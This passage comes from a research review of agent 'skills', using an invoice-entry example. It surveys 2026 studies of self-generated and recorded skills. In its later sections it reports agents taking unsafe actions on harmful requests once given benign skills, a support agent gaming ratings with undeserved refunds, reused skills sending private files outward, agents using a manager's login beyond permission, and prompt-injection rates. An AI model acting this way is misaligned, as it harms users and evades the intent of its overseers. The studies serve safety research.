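| GPT-5.5 | 74.73 → 85.27 | 74.47 → 81.97 | 73.45 → 81.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.53 → 86.20 | 79.23 → 82.34 | 83.30 → 87.23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.38 → 44.56 | 32.52 → 36.36 | 42.94 → 51.58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.27 → 34.11 | 27.48 → 33.41 | 27.80 → 36.25 |

On the original tasks, the gains ranged from 4.67 to 10.54 points on MyPCBench and from 3.11 to 7.50 on OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.5 improved most. It fully completed 31 of the 64 MyPCBench tasks with skills, up from 15 without them.

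These two tests used the same tasks that people had demonstrated, so they are a poor guide to generalization. Similarly, if the bookkeeper tested the invoice skill on the recorded week, all three rules would send the same two emails, so the test would not show which rule the skill follows.

#### Changed requirements

The last column of the table comes from a better test of reuse. The researchers made a variant of each MyPCBench task in the same app and gave the agents the skills made from the original tasks. In one pair of tasks, a Friday evening flight to New York became a Tuesday morning flight to Philadelphia. In another, the demonstration was about the three largest holdings in an account, and the agent then had to pick the two smallest. The skills still raised scores by 3.93 to 8.64 points, so they contained more than the correct answer to one task.

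But the agents received every new requirement in writing, along with a note that the request took priority over the skill. An agent with a skill about the largest holdings could read in the request that it now needed the smallest. When the bookkeeper types "enter this week's invoices", the request doesn't mention the $500 rule, and the agent has only the skill to rely on. *Work2Skill* shows that knowledge of an app can carry over from one task to another, but it doesn't test whether a model can infer an unstated rule from the screen.

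The restaurant skill shows how a detail specific to one request can remain in a general procedure. The original request was to book a table for ten and find three other restaurants around Scranton as a fallback. The finished skill takes the restaurant, date and party size as inputs, but several of its steps still refer to restaurants in the Scranton area. One booking can't show whether the user always eats near Scranton or only did so that time.

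#### Transfer between models

The quality of a skill depended on the model that wrote it. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest of the four, scored 24.27 on MyPCBench without a skill, 34.11 with its own skills and 36.66 with skills written by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 74.73 without a skill and only 75.81 with skills written by Qwen3.5-9B. The bookkeeper therefore has a reason to use a strong model to write the skill, even if a cheaper one will run it each week. However, even with skills written by GPT-5.5, the small model scored less than half as much as GPT-5.5 did.

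#### What the recording needs to contain

The researchers also removed parts of the evidence and had GPT-5.5 write the MyPCBench skills again. Without the still images linked to particular actions, the score fell by 10.63 points to 74.64, about the same as with no skill. The model could still open the video, so it seems to have needed help finding the right moments. When the researchers removed the input log and the markings on the images, the number of fully completed tasks fell from 31 to 17.

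Skills written from video alone did worse than skills written from a plain list of actions that named each button and field. This may partly explain the weak results in *LegacyWorld*, and it suggests that Microsoft's option to make a skill from an existing video will often produce a worse one. Scores were about four points lower when the order for examining the evidence was fixed, but with only 64 tasks, that difference could be partly chance.

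#### When guidance hurt

*Work2Skill* reports average scores, so a gain may hide tasks that its skills made worse. Its results for two competing methods show that guidance made from a demonstration can also lower the average. For one method, ShowUI-Aloha, the researchers gave agents an ordered list of the demonstrated actions. On the original tasks, the agents scored lower with this list than with no guidance in six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With text from the other method, Demo2Tutorial, they scored lower in two of the eight.

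The losses were mostly small, between about 0.3 and 2.7 points. The researchers had also reduced both methods to text, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Still, the results suggest that a step-by-step account of what someone did is not enough. In the restaurant task, agents with guidance from the competing methods made the main booking but didn't save the two fallback restaurants as favorites. The agent with *Work2Skill*'s guidance, which was to finish the fallback steps before confirming the booking and to check both at the end, met all eight requirements.

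### Workflow-to-Skill: keeping guesses apart from observations

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow-to-Skill*, worked on what a model should keep from a record of past work. They argue that an ordinary summary tends to lose rare branches and safety checks, because these take up little of the record. Their method, published in June, sorts the evidence into separate parts before it writes any instructions. For the invoice job, the parts would be:

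- **Routing header:** when to use the skill, such as when someone asks to enter supplier invoices.
- **Workflow:** the steps and their order, from downloading the invoices to reporting the totals.
- **Semantics:** the goal of each step and how to make decisions there, including the $500 rule.
- **Attachments:** the tools, files and constraints, such as the portal, the spreadsheet and any approval that a step needs.

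The method also records whether each statement comes directly from the evidence, is inferred from repeated behavior, or concerns something that never came up. The two emails to the manager would count as observed and the $500 rule as inferred. What to do with an unreadable invoice would be unobserved, so the skill should include a note or a question about it instead of a made-up instruction. These labels don't establish which rule is right, but they show the bookkeeper which lines are guesses that should be checked.

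After drafting the skill, the method compares it with the evidence to find missing branches, contradictions and vague steps, then repairs the affected parts. For instance, if the draft says to email "important" invoices, the method would revise the decision rule without changing the order of steps.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by trying to reconstruct 70 existing skills from examples of their use. They scored each reconstruction by how closely it behaved like the original. Their method averaged 0.503, against 0.455 for Anthropic's Skill Creator, which drafts skills through an interview. The difference is 0.048, which they report as a 10.5% improvement relative to Skill Creator's score. If a perfect match scores 1, as seems likely, both methods failed to reproduce much of the original behavior.

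The advantage also varied by type of skill. On skills that had steps, decision rules and attachments, the new method scored 0.652 and Skill Creator 0.613. On skills with steps and attachments but no explicit decision rules, the new method scored lower, at 0.480 compared with 0.550. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of working out which tool or constraint belongs to which step.

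Their method also used much more data than a single recording. For skills with several steps, they collected ten examples of every path through the procedure. In the invoice job, that would mean ten cases in which the bookkeeper emailed the manager and ten in which the bookkeeper did not. The real recording has only two emails, both about invoices from Northgate.

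## Do skills that a model writes for itself make it more reliable?

Skills that a model writes for itself don't make it more reliable on average, unless something other than the model's own judgment checks them. In several experiments from 2026, agents using skills they had written from general knowledge succeeded about as often as agents with no skill, or less often. Skills written by people helped on the same tasks, and so did skills that a model revised after seeing test results. A model also writes the text of a recorded skill, so the poor results may apply there too.

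### Early agents that stored their own procedures

Models were writing their own skills before the SKILL.md format existed. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft and used GPT-4 to write small programs for jobs such as crafting a stone shovel. The agent ran each program in the game, read any error messages and revised the code. It added the program to its library only after a second copy of GPT-4 judged that the job was done.

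In a new game world, Voyager completed four unfamiliar tasks on every attempt, averaging 18 to 21 rounds of prompting per task. Without its skill library, it averaged 26 to 36 rounds and made a diamond pickaxe in only two of three attempts. The game supplied much of the feedback, since the agent could check its inventory for the pickaxe. An agent working in an accounts office gets no such signal when it sends the manager the wrong invoice.

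Later systems moved from games to other work. Agent Workflow Memory (2024) drew reusable workflows from records of an agent's runs and removed the details specific to each run, as Chalef, Evans and colleagues describe in *Learning by Doing* (2026). SkillWeaver (2025) had web agents discover and improve skills. These systems are now mostly of historical interest, but Voyager's checking step is still useful. According to *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of the field, libraries that check a skill before storing it usually outperform those that accept whatever the agent proposes.

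### SkillsBench and its three conditions

SkillsBench, the benchmark used in the paired comparisons described earlier, also tests skills that agents write for themselves. Li and colleagues selected its 87 tasks from 400 that contributors proposed. The selected tasks cover eight fields, including finance, office work and science. Each has instructions written by a person, a reference solution and an automatic checker that inspects the files the agent leaves behind.

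An attempt passes only if every check succeeds. In one earthquake task, an agent identified the right earthquake and passed seven of eight checks, but the attempt failed because the agent gave the distance to the nearest plate boundary as 3,562 km instead of 3,878 km.

Agents attempt the tasks with no skill, with a curated skill (one written or checked by people who know the task) or with a self-generated skill. Curated skills must apply to a whole class of tasks and may not contain file names or answers from the test, but some still come close to a solution. For a task about finding days of flooding, the three curated skills give the data source, where to find the flood thresholds and code for counting the days. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* criticizes them as almost a complete solution guide, so the gains from curated skills are probably close to the most a user could expect.

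The self-generated condition has two sessions. In the first, an agent sees the task and its environment but not the curated skills. It uses skill-creator, Anthropic's skill for writing skills, and is told to write a reusable skill without solving the task. In the second, a fresh agent attempts the task with the new skill but without seeing the first agent's reasoning, to test whether the skill is useful by itself.

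| Agent | No skill | Self-generated | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-generated skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points, while curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. A few self-generated runs are missing, which could explain at most about three points of any agent's drop.

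Older articles give different figures for SkillsBench, a loss of 1.3 points with self-generated skills and a gain of 16.2 with curated ones. These figures come from the February 2026 version of the paper, which used 84 tasks and older models. In that version, the agent wrote a procedure and then solved the task in the same session, so nobody tested whether a fresh agent could use the procedure. The increase in the loss from 1.3 to about 10 points therefore doesn't mean that models have become worse at writing skills.

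### Why the self-generated skills did badly

Li and colleagues read the records of 12 runs, which they chose mainly because the conditions gave very different results. They found several problems:

- **The second agent often ignored the skill.** In 10 of 12 runs examined on Codex and Gemini CLI, it never listed, read or mentioned the new skill.
- **Writing the skill took time from the task.** On Claude Code, the two sessions ran back to back in one environment. In one run the first agent produced a correct 3D file, but left it in a temporary folder because its instructions were not to solve the task. The run ended before the second agent had produced anything.
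- **The second agent trusted wrong assumptions.** In a task about weighing a scanned object, the new skill stated that the measurements were in millimeters and included a script to convert them. Both agents that used it ran the script without question and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

The curated skill for the scanning task warned against assuming millimeters, but Li and colleagues later changed the checker to also accept answers based on that assumption. This case is therefore better evidence that agents follow a skill's assumptions than that the assumption was unreasonable.

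In the clearest success, the first agent wrote a skill that listed the exact faulty parts of an app and the items the checker would inspect. The skill contained the answers to one task and would have been little use on another app.

This account doesn't explain why pass rates on Codex and Gemini CLI fell by more than 11 points. A skill that an agent never opens can't mislead it, so if most agents ignored their skills, the pass rates should have stayed close to those with no skill. The 12 runs may not be typical, and part of the fall may come from comparing runs made at different times. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same skill's pass rate on SkillsBench shifts from one batch of runs to another. The evidence that self-generated skills don't help is stronger than the evidence that they do this much harm.

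*Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) also found no real benefit from self-generated skills, on a separate benchmark of investment tasks. Across eight models, the average score on a scale of 0 to 100 was 36.6 with no skill, 37.1 with self-generated skills and 52.8 with curated ones. The 16.2-point gain from curated skills matches the old SkillsBench figure only by coincidence. *FinSkillBench* (2026), an earlier paper on the same benchmark, reports that agents loaded their own skills in 97.7% of attempts, so the problem here was not that agents ignored the skills.

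Bek and colleagues also tested the two parts of a curated skill separately. Written instructions alone added 5.6 points, and calculation programs that had been tested added 19.5. Much of the work in the study was heavy computation, unlike the invoice job. Still, a recording mainly produces written instructions, so we shouldn't expect it to provide the full gain of a curated skill.

### What a model leaves out

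A model's general knowledge also affects how it edits someone else's skill. Guo and colleagues asked six models to find problems in expert-written skills and improve them, without running the skills or seeing any test results. Each model then worked as an agent using its own rewritten skills. On SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite and by 14.6 after thirty.

To see what had gone missing, the researchers had each model write ten skills of its own from a one-sentence description of the topic, then checked which parts of the expert's skill also appeared in those ten. The models mostly kept what they would have written anyway. Across three benchmarks, 84.2% of the parts that appeared in all ten skills survived thirty rewrites, compared with 23.1% of the parts that appeared in none.

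When the researchers put back the lost material that the model had never written by itself, the pass rate recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points. Putting back the other lost material recovered 4.4 points.

A model could probably write most of the bookkeeper's invoice skill unaided, including the steps for downloading invoices and adding rows. The bookkeeper would have to supply the rule that this manager wants to see invoices over $500. That rule is also one of the most likely to disappear or become vague if the bookkeeper later asks an assistant to "improve" the skill. In the experiment, one rewrite was enough to do damage, so the office's own rules would be worth checking after every edit.

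Guo and colleagues found a safer way to improve a skill. They left the expert's text unchanged, marked the parts that the model had never written by itself, and added an instruction for the agent to follow those parts closely. This raised the average pass rate by 4.8 points.

### Skills that improve through repeated testing

Models can write much better skills when they see how the skills perform. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) had one agent write a skill and other agents try it on a practice version of the task. The first agent then compared the successful and failed attempts and revised the skill. Agents passed 56.8% of separate test versions with these skills, 43.6% with curated ones and 29.9% with none.

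*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method in October. An agent runs the current skill on practice tasks, reads the record of each attempt and looks for the cause of any failure. It then writes one or two new versions, predicts what each change will fix and states what result would prove the prediction wrong. The new versions are scored on a test, and a separate agent that hasn't seen the first agent's reasoning reviews them. The first agent chooses which version to keep and whether to continue, up to a limit of four new versions.

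In one task, an agent had to export the parts of a 3D scene. The starting skill had no specific guidance and failed every test attempt. In a practice run, the individual parts were correct but the combined files were not, and the agent traced the fault to how it had grouped and positioned the parts. It added a script that grouped and positioned them correctly, and the new skill passed all five test attempts.

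Tao and colleagues used the same loop to improve the instructions that guide the loop. Under one new rule, the agent may keep a revised skill that scores no better than the old one only if the record shows progress on the failure the revision was meant to fix. Without this extra stage of improving the instructions, the final pass rate was 55.9% instead of 60.7%.

The table gives the results for GPT-6 Luna running in Codex, with separate columns for the two groups of tasks closest to bookkeeping:

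| Skill | All 83 tasks | Office work, 14 tasks | Finance and economics, 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 68.6% | 28.9% |
| Self-generated | 42.9% | 67.1% | 17.8% |
| Curated | 56.4% | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5% | 74.3% | 28.9% |
| Skill∞ | 60.7% | 70.0% | 26.7% |

These figures aren't comparable with those in the earlier SkillsBench table, because Tao and colleagues defined a pass differently. The Skill∞ skills, made through repeated testing, beat the human experts' curated skills overall but not in every field. They only matched the curated skills on office tasks and did slightly worse than no skill on finance tasks. The groups are small, so different results on one or two attempts could change that order. The largest gain was in mathematics, where the pass rate rose from 36% with no skill to 92%, but that group had only five tasks.

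#### The feedback that an ordinary user lacks

The loop depends on practice tasks with automatic scores, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method only suits work that a program can score reliably. While revising a skill, the agent could also read the practice tasks' checkers and reference solutions. The method also takes a lot of computing. Each skill used about 8.7 million input tokens, although most of these were repeated text that the system had stored.

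To use this method, the bookkeeper would need a copy of the portal and spreadsheet where mistakes do no harm, several past weeks of invoices, and a correct list of which ones went to the manager. The bookkeeper's sent mail might supply the list. Someone would have to build the copy and write a program to compare the agent's emails with the list. Even a good pass rate would show only that the agent got the job done, not that it acted safely along the way.

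Simpler feedback may be enough to get some benefit. Chalef and colleagues work for Zep, which sells a service that makes skills from records of agents' runs. The service checks for confirmation of success from a tool, an authorized person or an outside system, and doesn't treat an agent's own report of success as strong evidence. In the company's tests, skills made from a strong model's runs raised the pass rates of three weaker models by 4.5 to 18.8 points.

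Most of that gain came on tasks that the strong model had already solved, and the main tests didn't include new tasks. Even so, the bookkeeper could provide this kind of feedback by checking the emails after each run to confirm that the right invoices went out.

### When the agent has to find the right skill

A good skill helps only if the agent opens it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, the April 2026 study that criticized the flood skills, measured how much of the benefit survives when the agent has to choose. The researchers collected 34,198 public skills and tested agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks, making the choice harder in stages:

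| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Curated, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Curated, agent decides what to load | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Curated, mixed with irrelevant skills | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Agent searches a large collection that includes the curated skills | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches the collection without the curated skills | 38.4% | 19.7% |
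| None | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Claude's advantage over having no skill shrank from 20 points to 3. Qwen and a third model, Kimi K2.5, ended slightly below their results with no skill. The researchers suggest that weaker models are more easily misled by skills that don't fit the task.

Part of the problem was that Claude often didn't choose all the right skills. With only the curated skills available, it opened all of them in 49% of runs, and this fell to 31% when irrelevant skills were mixed in. Searching the large collection caused further losses, because even the best search method put only about two-thirds of the right skills among its first five results.

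The researchers also let agents improve the skills they had found. Each agent attempted the task, judged its own result without a checker and combined the useful parts into new skills. With the curated skills in the collection, this raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% but lowered Kimi's from 33.5% to 26.7%. Without them, Claude gained nothing, because the agent could not make up for the missing material.

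Few people who record their own work will have thousands of skills installed. If two of their skills sound alike, they can avoid most of the risk by naming the right one in the request. Naming the skill resembles the condition in the first row of the table, where both models did best.

### What this means for recorded skills

None of these experiments tested a skill made from a recording of a person at work. The self-generated skills in SkillsBench had no human source, so their failure doesn't show that recorded skills will fail. A recording can supply knowledge that models leave out, such as which portal the office uses and what the bookkeeper does with a large invoice. The gains in *Work2Skill*, where people demonstrated the tasks, are consistent with this.

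The good results for curated skills don't carry over to the bookkeeper's skill either. Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter on a quality scale, and reviewers checked them for errors. The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The bookkeeper's skill would have a human source, but a model would write it and perhaps nobody would review it. SkillsBench also runs in a text terminal, while much office work takes place in browsers and desktop apps.

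Even the curated skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Often the skill prescribed one elaborate method, with no guidance on when a simpler one would do. A skill made from a recording could easily have the same fault, because the recording shows only the method the person used that day.

How much a recorded skill helps probably depends on how much of the person's own knowledge it contains, which is another reason for the bookkeeper to state the $500 rule during the recording.

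## Can a harmless skill make an agent act unsafely?

A harmless skill can make an agent act unsafely, at least when someone asks it to do something harmful. In a study from November 2026, skills that contained nothing objectionable made agents better at ordinary tasks, but also more likely to act unsafely when given harmful requests. There is less evidence about ordinary requests, such as "enter this week's invoices", and it comes from other studies.

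### The same requests with and without skills

In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) count a skill as benign if it describes how to do legitimate work and contains no harmful goal or deliberately unsafe instruction. The bookkeeper's invoice skill would qualify. In their opening example, a user tells an agent to microwave a cellphone. The agent recognizes the danger and refuses when it has no skills, but when it has ordinary household skills, it recognizes the danger and still microwaves the phone.

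The researchers ran five models on three benchmarks, each of which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on related tasks. AgentHarm has 101 pairs, and its harmful requests involve acts such as fraud and harassment that an agent could carry out through online tools. LPS-Bench has 65 pairs about computer work, such as editing files and using a browser. SafeAgentBench has 150 pairs about a simulated household robot.

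For the main test, GPT-5.4-nano wrote skills from records of successful runs on harmless tasks, replacing names and values with placeholders. Its input included no harmful requests. For each new request, a search program picked the three closest skills and gave the model their full text. The model, tools and starting conditions were the same with and without skills. In Codex or Cowork, an agent would first have to decide to open a skill, so skills may influence it less often than they did in this test.

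The study measures harm in two ways. The unsafe action rate is the share of runs on harmful requests in which the agent took at least one action that broke a safety rule. The attack success rate is the share in which it achieved the harmful goal. Suppose someone asks an agent to steal suppliers' bank details, and it downloads them but fails to send them anywhere. That run would count toward the first rate but not the second.

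These are the averages for the five models, without and then with skills:

| Benchmark | Accuracy on harmless requests | Unsafe action rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench (household robot) | 64.1% → 71.5% | 55.2% → 70.9% | 32.6% → 44.7% |
| AgentHarm (online tools) | 64.6% → 75.4% | 24.7% → 30.9% | 10.3% → 12.7% |
| LPS-Bench (computer work) | 32.3% → 45.0% | 49.5% → 58.5% | 33.0% → 37.0% |
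| All three | 53.7% → 64.0% | 43.1% → 53.4% | 25.3% → 31.4% |

Accuracy and the unsafe action rate both rose by 10.3 percentage points, though the matching figures are a coincidence. The unsafe action rate rose in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by between 1.2 and 21 points.

Expert-written skills were no safer. They raised accuracy by 8.7 points but also raised the unsafe action rate by 12.7 points, so carefully writing a correct skill by hand doesn't avoid the problem.

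Zhang and colleagues also compared individual runs of Qwen3-30B with and without skills. Of the 151 harmful requests that the model had handled safely without skills, it took an unsafe action on 50 when it had them. Of the 165 it had handled unsafely without skills, it handled only 11 safely with them. Chance alone should have produced about as many changes in each direction.

In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent never achieved the harmful goal, so a test that counted only completed harm would have missed them. A failed theft of bank details is still serious for an office if the agent has already copied them to a shared folder.

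### Why would ordinary instructions do this?

A skill describes how to do a task, but not whether the task is allowed this time. For example, the invoice skill explains how to download invoices and attach them to an email, and those steps are just as useful to someone who wants to send the firm's invoices to a competitor. Zhang and colleagues propose this as the main reason for the rise, and they tested this explanation by changing what the agents read.

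In one test, each agent received the skills that best matched the request, skills chosen at random from the same collection, or unrelated text of the same length. The average unsafe action rate was 53.4% with matched skills, 43.4% with random skills and 39.1% with unrelated text, so the extra length of the prompt doesn't explain the higher rate with matched skills.

The average rate with no added text was 43.1%, almost the same as with random skills. But random skills raised the rate by about 8 points on the household tasks and lowered it by about 6 on AgentHarm. One possible reason for the increase is that household skills resemble one another, so even a random one often contains a usable step.

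The next test removed parts of the matched skills, again with Qwen3-30B. Removing the numbered steps lowered the unsafe action rate by 19.4 points on the household tasks, 13.9 on AgentHarm and 7.7 on LPS-Bench. Removing the descriptions but keeping the steps had mixed effects, from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 4.9.

In a third comparison, which is closer to what the recording products do, the researchers replaced each skill with the record of the run it came from. The unsafe action rate was 6 to 16 percentage points lower with the raw records. Turning a record into general instructions seems to add to the risk, although the two texts also differed in length and wording. The records also came from agents' runs, not from people's screens.

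*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) supports the idea that a skill's steps matter most. It compares runs with and without skills and classifies how agents used them. The skill gave the agent a stable procedure to follow in 65.7% of cases and supplied missing facts in only 4.5%.

It is less clear whether skills make agents more willing to act unsafely or only more able to. An agent that was already trying to commit fraud but kept using a tool incorrectly could look safe until a skill taught it the right format. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in a related experiment in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave agents notes saved from successful harmless tasks, then read the runs that had changed from safe to unsafe. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the notes had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output in 9% of the changed web runs and 39% of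 the changed household runs. In the others, the notes had supplied actions to carry out. Better formatting therefore explains part of the rise in unsafe behavior, especially on household tasks, but not most of it.

Even without a skill, agents tend to carry on with tasks they should question. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 90 computer tasks that were unsafe, ambiguous or impossible. On average, the models still pursued the goal in 80.8% of cases. Their reasoning often focused on how to act, with little about whether they should. A skill gives more instructions on how to act to an agent that already focuses on that.

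### Improving a skill for ordinary work

The bookkeeper would judge a skill by whether it gets the invoices done, and correct it when it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues automated this kind of correction. On two of the benchmarks, each of the five models worked through harmless tasks, and GPT-5.4-nano proposed changes to the skills based on the results. The system kept a change only if the average score on harmless tasks improved and the share of fully completed tasks didn't fall.

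After 100 rounds, performance on harmless tasks had risen by a further 9.6 points on average. The unsafe action rate had risen by another 4.9 points and the attack success rate by 5.4. All ten final collections of skills had a higher unsafe action rate than the collections they started from.

The process didn't reward unsafe behavior, but it didn't penalize it either, because the scores came only from harmless tasks. The repeated testing described in the previous section has the same weakness.

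### How far do the results reach?

All the unsafe runs in this study began with a harmful request, so the rates don't describe ordinary office use, where the bookkeeper isn't asking for fraud. The study is more relevant to a skill that several people share, or to an agent that takes requests from outside the firm, where the person who makes the request may not be the person who made the skill.

The household benchmark also had nearly half of the requests and the largest effect. Without it, the unsafe action rate would have risen by an average of about 7.6 points instead of 10.3.

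The five models were small. Four were open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters (a rough measure of size), and the fifth was GPT-5.4-nano. Even without skills, they took unsafe actions on 43% of the harmful requests. A stronger model that refuses nearly all such requests might be affected less.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in some larger models, although those models are now old too. After saving notes from harmless web tasks, GPT-4o completed 50% of the harmful tasks in a browser benchmark, up from 37%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 17% to 23%. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length, the rates stayed close to their original levels, at 38% and 17%. The notes were short and were not SKILL.md files, but like those files, they told the agent how to do tasks.

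#### When the request is harmless

For someone like the bookkeeper, it matters more whether a skill can cause harm that nobody asked for. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) distinguishes general mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button despite understanding the request, from unsafe unintended behaviors. An agent shows unsafe unintended behavior when it works toward a harmful outcome that the user didn't want, even though the request was harmless and nobody tampered with the environment. Sending a small Northgate invoice to the manager wouldn't be dangerous or very surprising, but deleting the old spreadsheet to make room for new rows could be an unsafe unintended behavior.

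A harmless request can also make danger harder for a model to recognize. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a benchmark in which every instruction is harmless and the harm becomes apparent only as the agent works. In its example, a task has both a harmless wording and an openly malicious one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complies with the harmless wording.

Unlike those two works, *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests skills. It uses harmless requests and 263 risky skills from public marketplaces. Of these skills, 139 were malicious. The other 124 could be safe if the user had clearly authorized what they did, but dangerous if the request was vague or the agent did more than the user had asked.

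Across 15 combinations of model and agent software, the agents carried out the unsafe action in 35.6% of cases with context-dependent skills and 22.0% with malicious ones. They also warned the user less often with context-dependent skills, in 51.4% of cases compared with 62.9%. Even the larger models in this study acted unsafely in some cases. Over both kinds of skill, Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 17.1% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 19.4%, even though all the agents had instructions to put the user's goal above the skill's.

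A recorded skill could easily belong to the second group. Suppose the manager was on vacation during the recorded week, and the bookkeeper had permission to use the manager's login to approve two invoices. A skill made from that recording could tell the agent to sign in as the manager and approve large invoices, without saying that the permission was only for that week.

Liu and colleagues picked the skills for their risks, so the 35.6% is not an estimate for skills in general. Their automatic filters kept about 1% of 175,891 public skills as risky candidates.

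A harmless skill can also make an agent do ordinary tasks wrong without breaking any safety rule. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 with relevant, non-malicious skills on two benchmarks made up mostly of software tasks. They confirmed 125 cases in which the agent failed with one skill but passed with no skill or with a similar one. In 86 of these, the skill led the agent to get a required part of the task wrong or leave it out. In 24 others, the agent put its work in the wrong place. These cases show that a skill can match a task's subject but be wrong for that particular task. Because the researchers searched for failures, the counts show which kinds occur, not how often.

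### Agents that reuse their own tools and habits

Some agents save small programs for later use, as Voyager did in Minecraft. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, using eight models and 25 pairs of requests. The first request in each pair gave the agent a reason to build a tool. The second looked similar but involved a hidden danger.

In one pair of requests, the agent first had to unpack an archive file into a folder, then unpack another archive that might contain a file designed to land outside the folder and overwrite part of the system. A safe program would check where each file was going. The agent had no obvious reason to add that check for the first request, and it could easily reuse what had already worked for the second.

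The agents handled the second request unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o. In just over half of the unsafe cases, the saved tool was faulty. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. The agents might have written equally careless code for the second request if they had no saved tool, but the main results don't include that comparison, so they don't show how much of the danger came from reuse.

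In another example, closer to office work, an agent made a tool that removed personal details from customer data, using a fixed list of items such as names and phone numbers. The agent later used the same tool, unchanged, on medical records. The list was complete for the customer data but didn't include ages and postal codes, so the tool left them in the medical records, where they can be enough to identify a patient.

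Saved memories caused similar problems. In one simulation, a customer service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then received a high rating after giving a customer an undeserved refund. It began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers jumped. When Shao and colleagues told agents in such situations to treat memories as references, not rules, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

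*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a saved skill can carry an unsafe step from one task to another. In its example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a small program that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard setup. Much later, in a new session, a user asks only for the standard setup. The agent finds the skill and sends the private files again. Without the skill, the agent handles the second request safely.

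The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method on sequences of harmful and harmless tasks. Each sequence ended with three harmless tasks in a new session, where only the saved skills remained. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. Unlike in the November study, the skills themselves had become unsafe, but the final requests were harmless, as the bookkeeper's would be.

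Mao and colleagues propose two safeguards. When an agent writes a skill, a second model reviews it and deletes or narrows any unsafe passages it finds, but can't add anything. When an agent later looks for a skill, the system ranks the candidates by usefulness minus risk, and it retires skills that have repeatedly led to harm. In tests with the agent OpenClaw, these safeguards cut the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. The first safeguard could help with the manager's login in the example above, if the reviewing model recognized that signing in as someone else was a problem.

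### Attaching conditions to a skill

If a skill leaves out when a step is allowed, one answer is to write that down. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHarness*, built a system, published in June, that attaches conditions of use to each skill. It learns from failures and risky moments as well as from successful runs. For the invoice job, the conditions might be:

- **Success pattern:** Add a row for each invoice. The step is done when the number of new rows equals the number of downloads.
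- **Lesson from a failure:** If the portal signs the user out partway through, find the last invoice entered before continuing.
- **Risk guard:** Email an invoice only after confirming that the address belongs to someone at the firm.

Before each step, the model that plans the work compares the risk guards with what is on the screen. If a guard isn't satisfied, the agent sets aside the saved steps and works out the next action from scratch, taking the risk into account. It might still finish the job.

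Chen and colleagues checked the learned skills against the rules of a benchmark for web agents, such as asking permission before certain actions. One of SkillHarness's 46 skills (2.2%) broke a rule, compared with 17 of 39 (43.6%) and 12 of 16 (75.0%) for two older methods, SkillWeaver and ASI. The paper's headline claim of a 57.1% reduction is the difference, in percentage points, between SkillHarness's violation rate and the average rate of the other two.

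Agents could still act unsafely when the text of their skills was safe. On the same benchmark, agents with no skills completed 17.5% of tasks, or 14.2% counting only those completed without breaking a rule. With SkillHarness, those figures rose to 38.9% and 31.3%. In both cases, about one in five completed tasks involved a violation.

The conditions did help on a second benchmark, in which web pages contained hostile instructions (the subject of the next section). Without them, the share of successful attacks rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. The share of completed tasks fell slightly, from 79.8% to 76.2%, so the conditions didn't make the agent less useful.

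SkillHarness needs a written safety policy to create its risk guards. Without one, it doesn't save the risks it notices. The benchmarks came with policies or with material the researchers could turn into one, but a small office may have neither. SkillHarness also learned its skills by exploring websites, and it used the failures it encountered there to help set the conditions. A recording of one successful week contains no failures to use this way. The bookkeeper could still add a condition in plain words, such as "only email invoices to addresses at our own firm."

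### Checking each action before it happens

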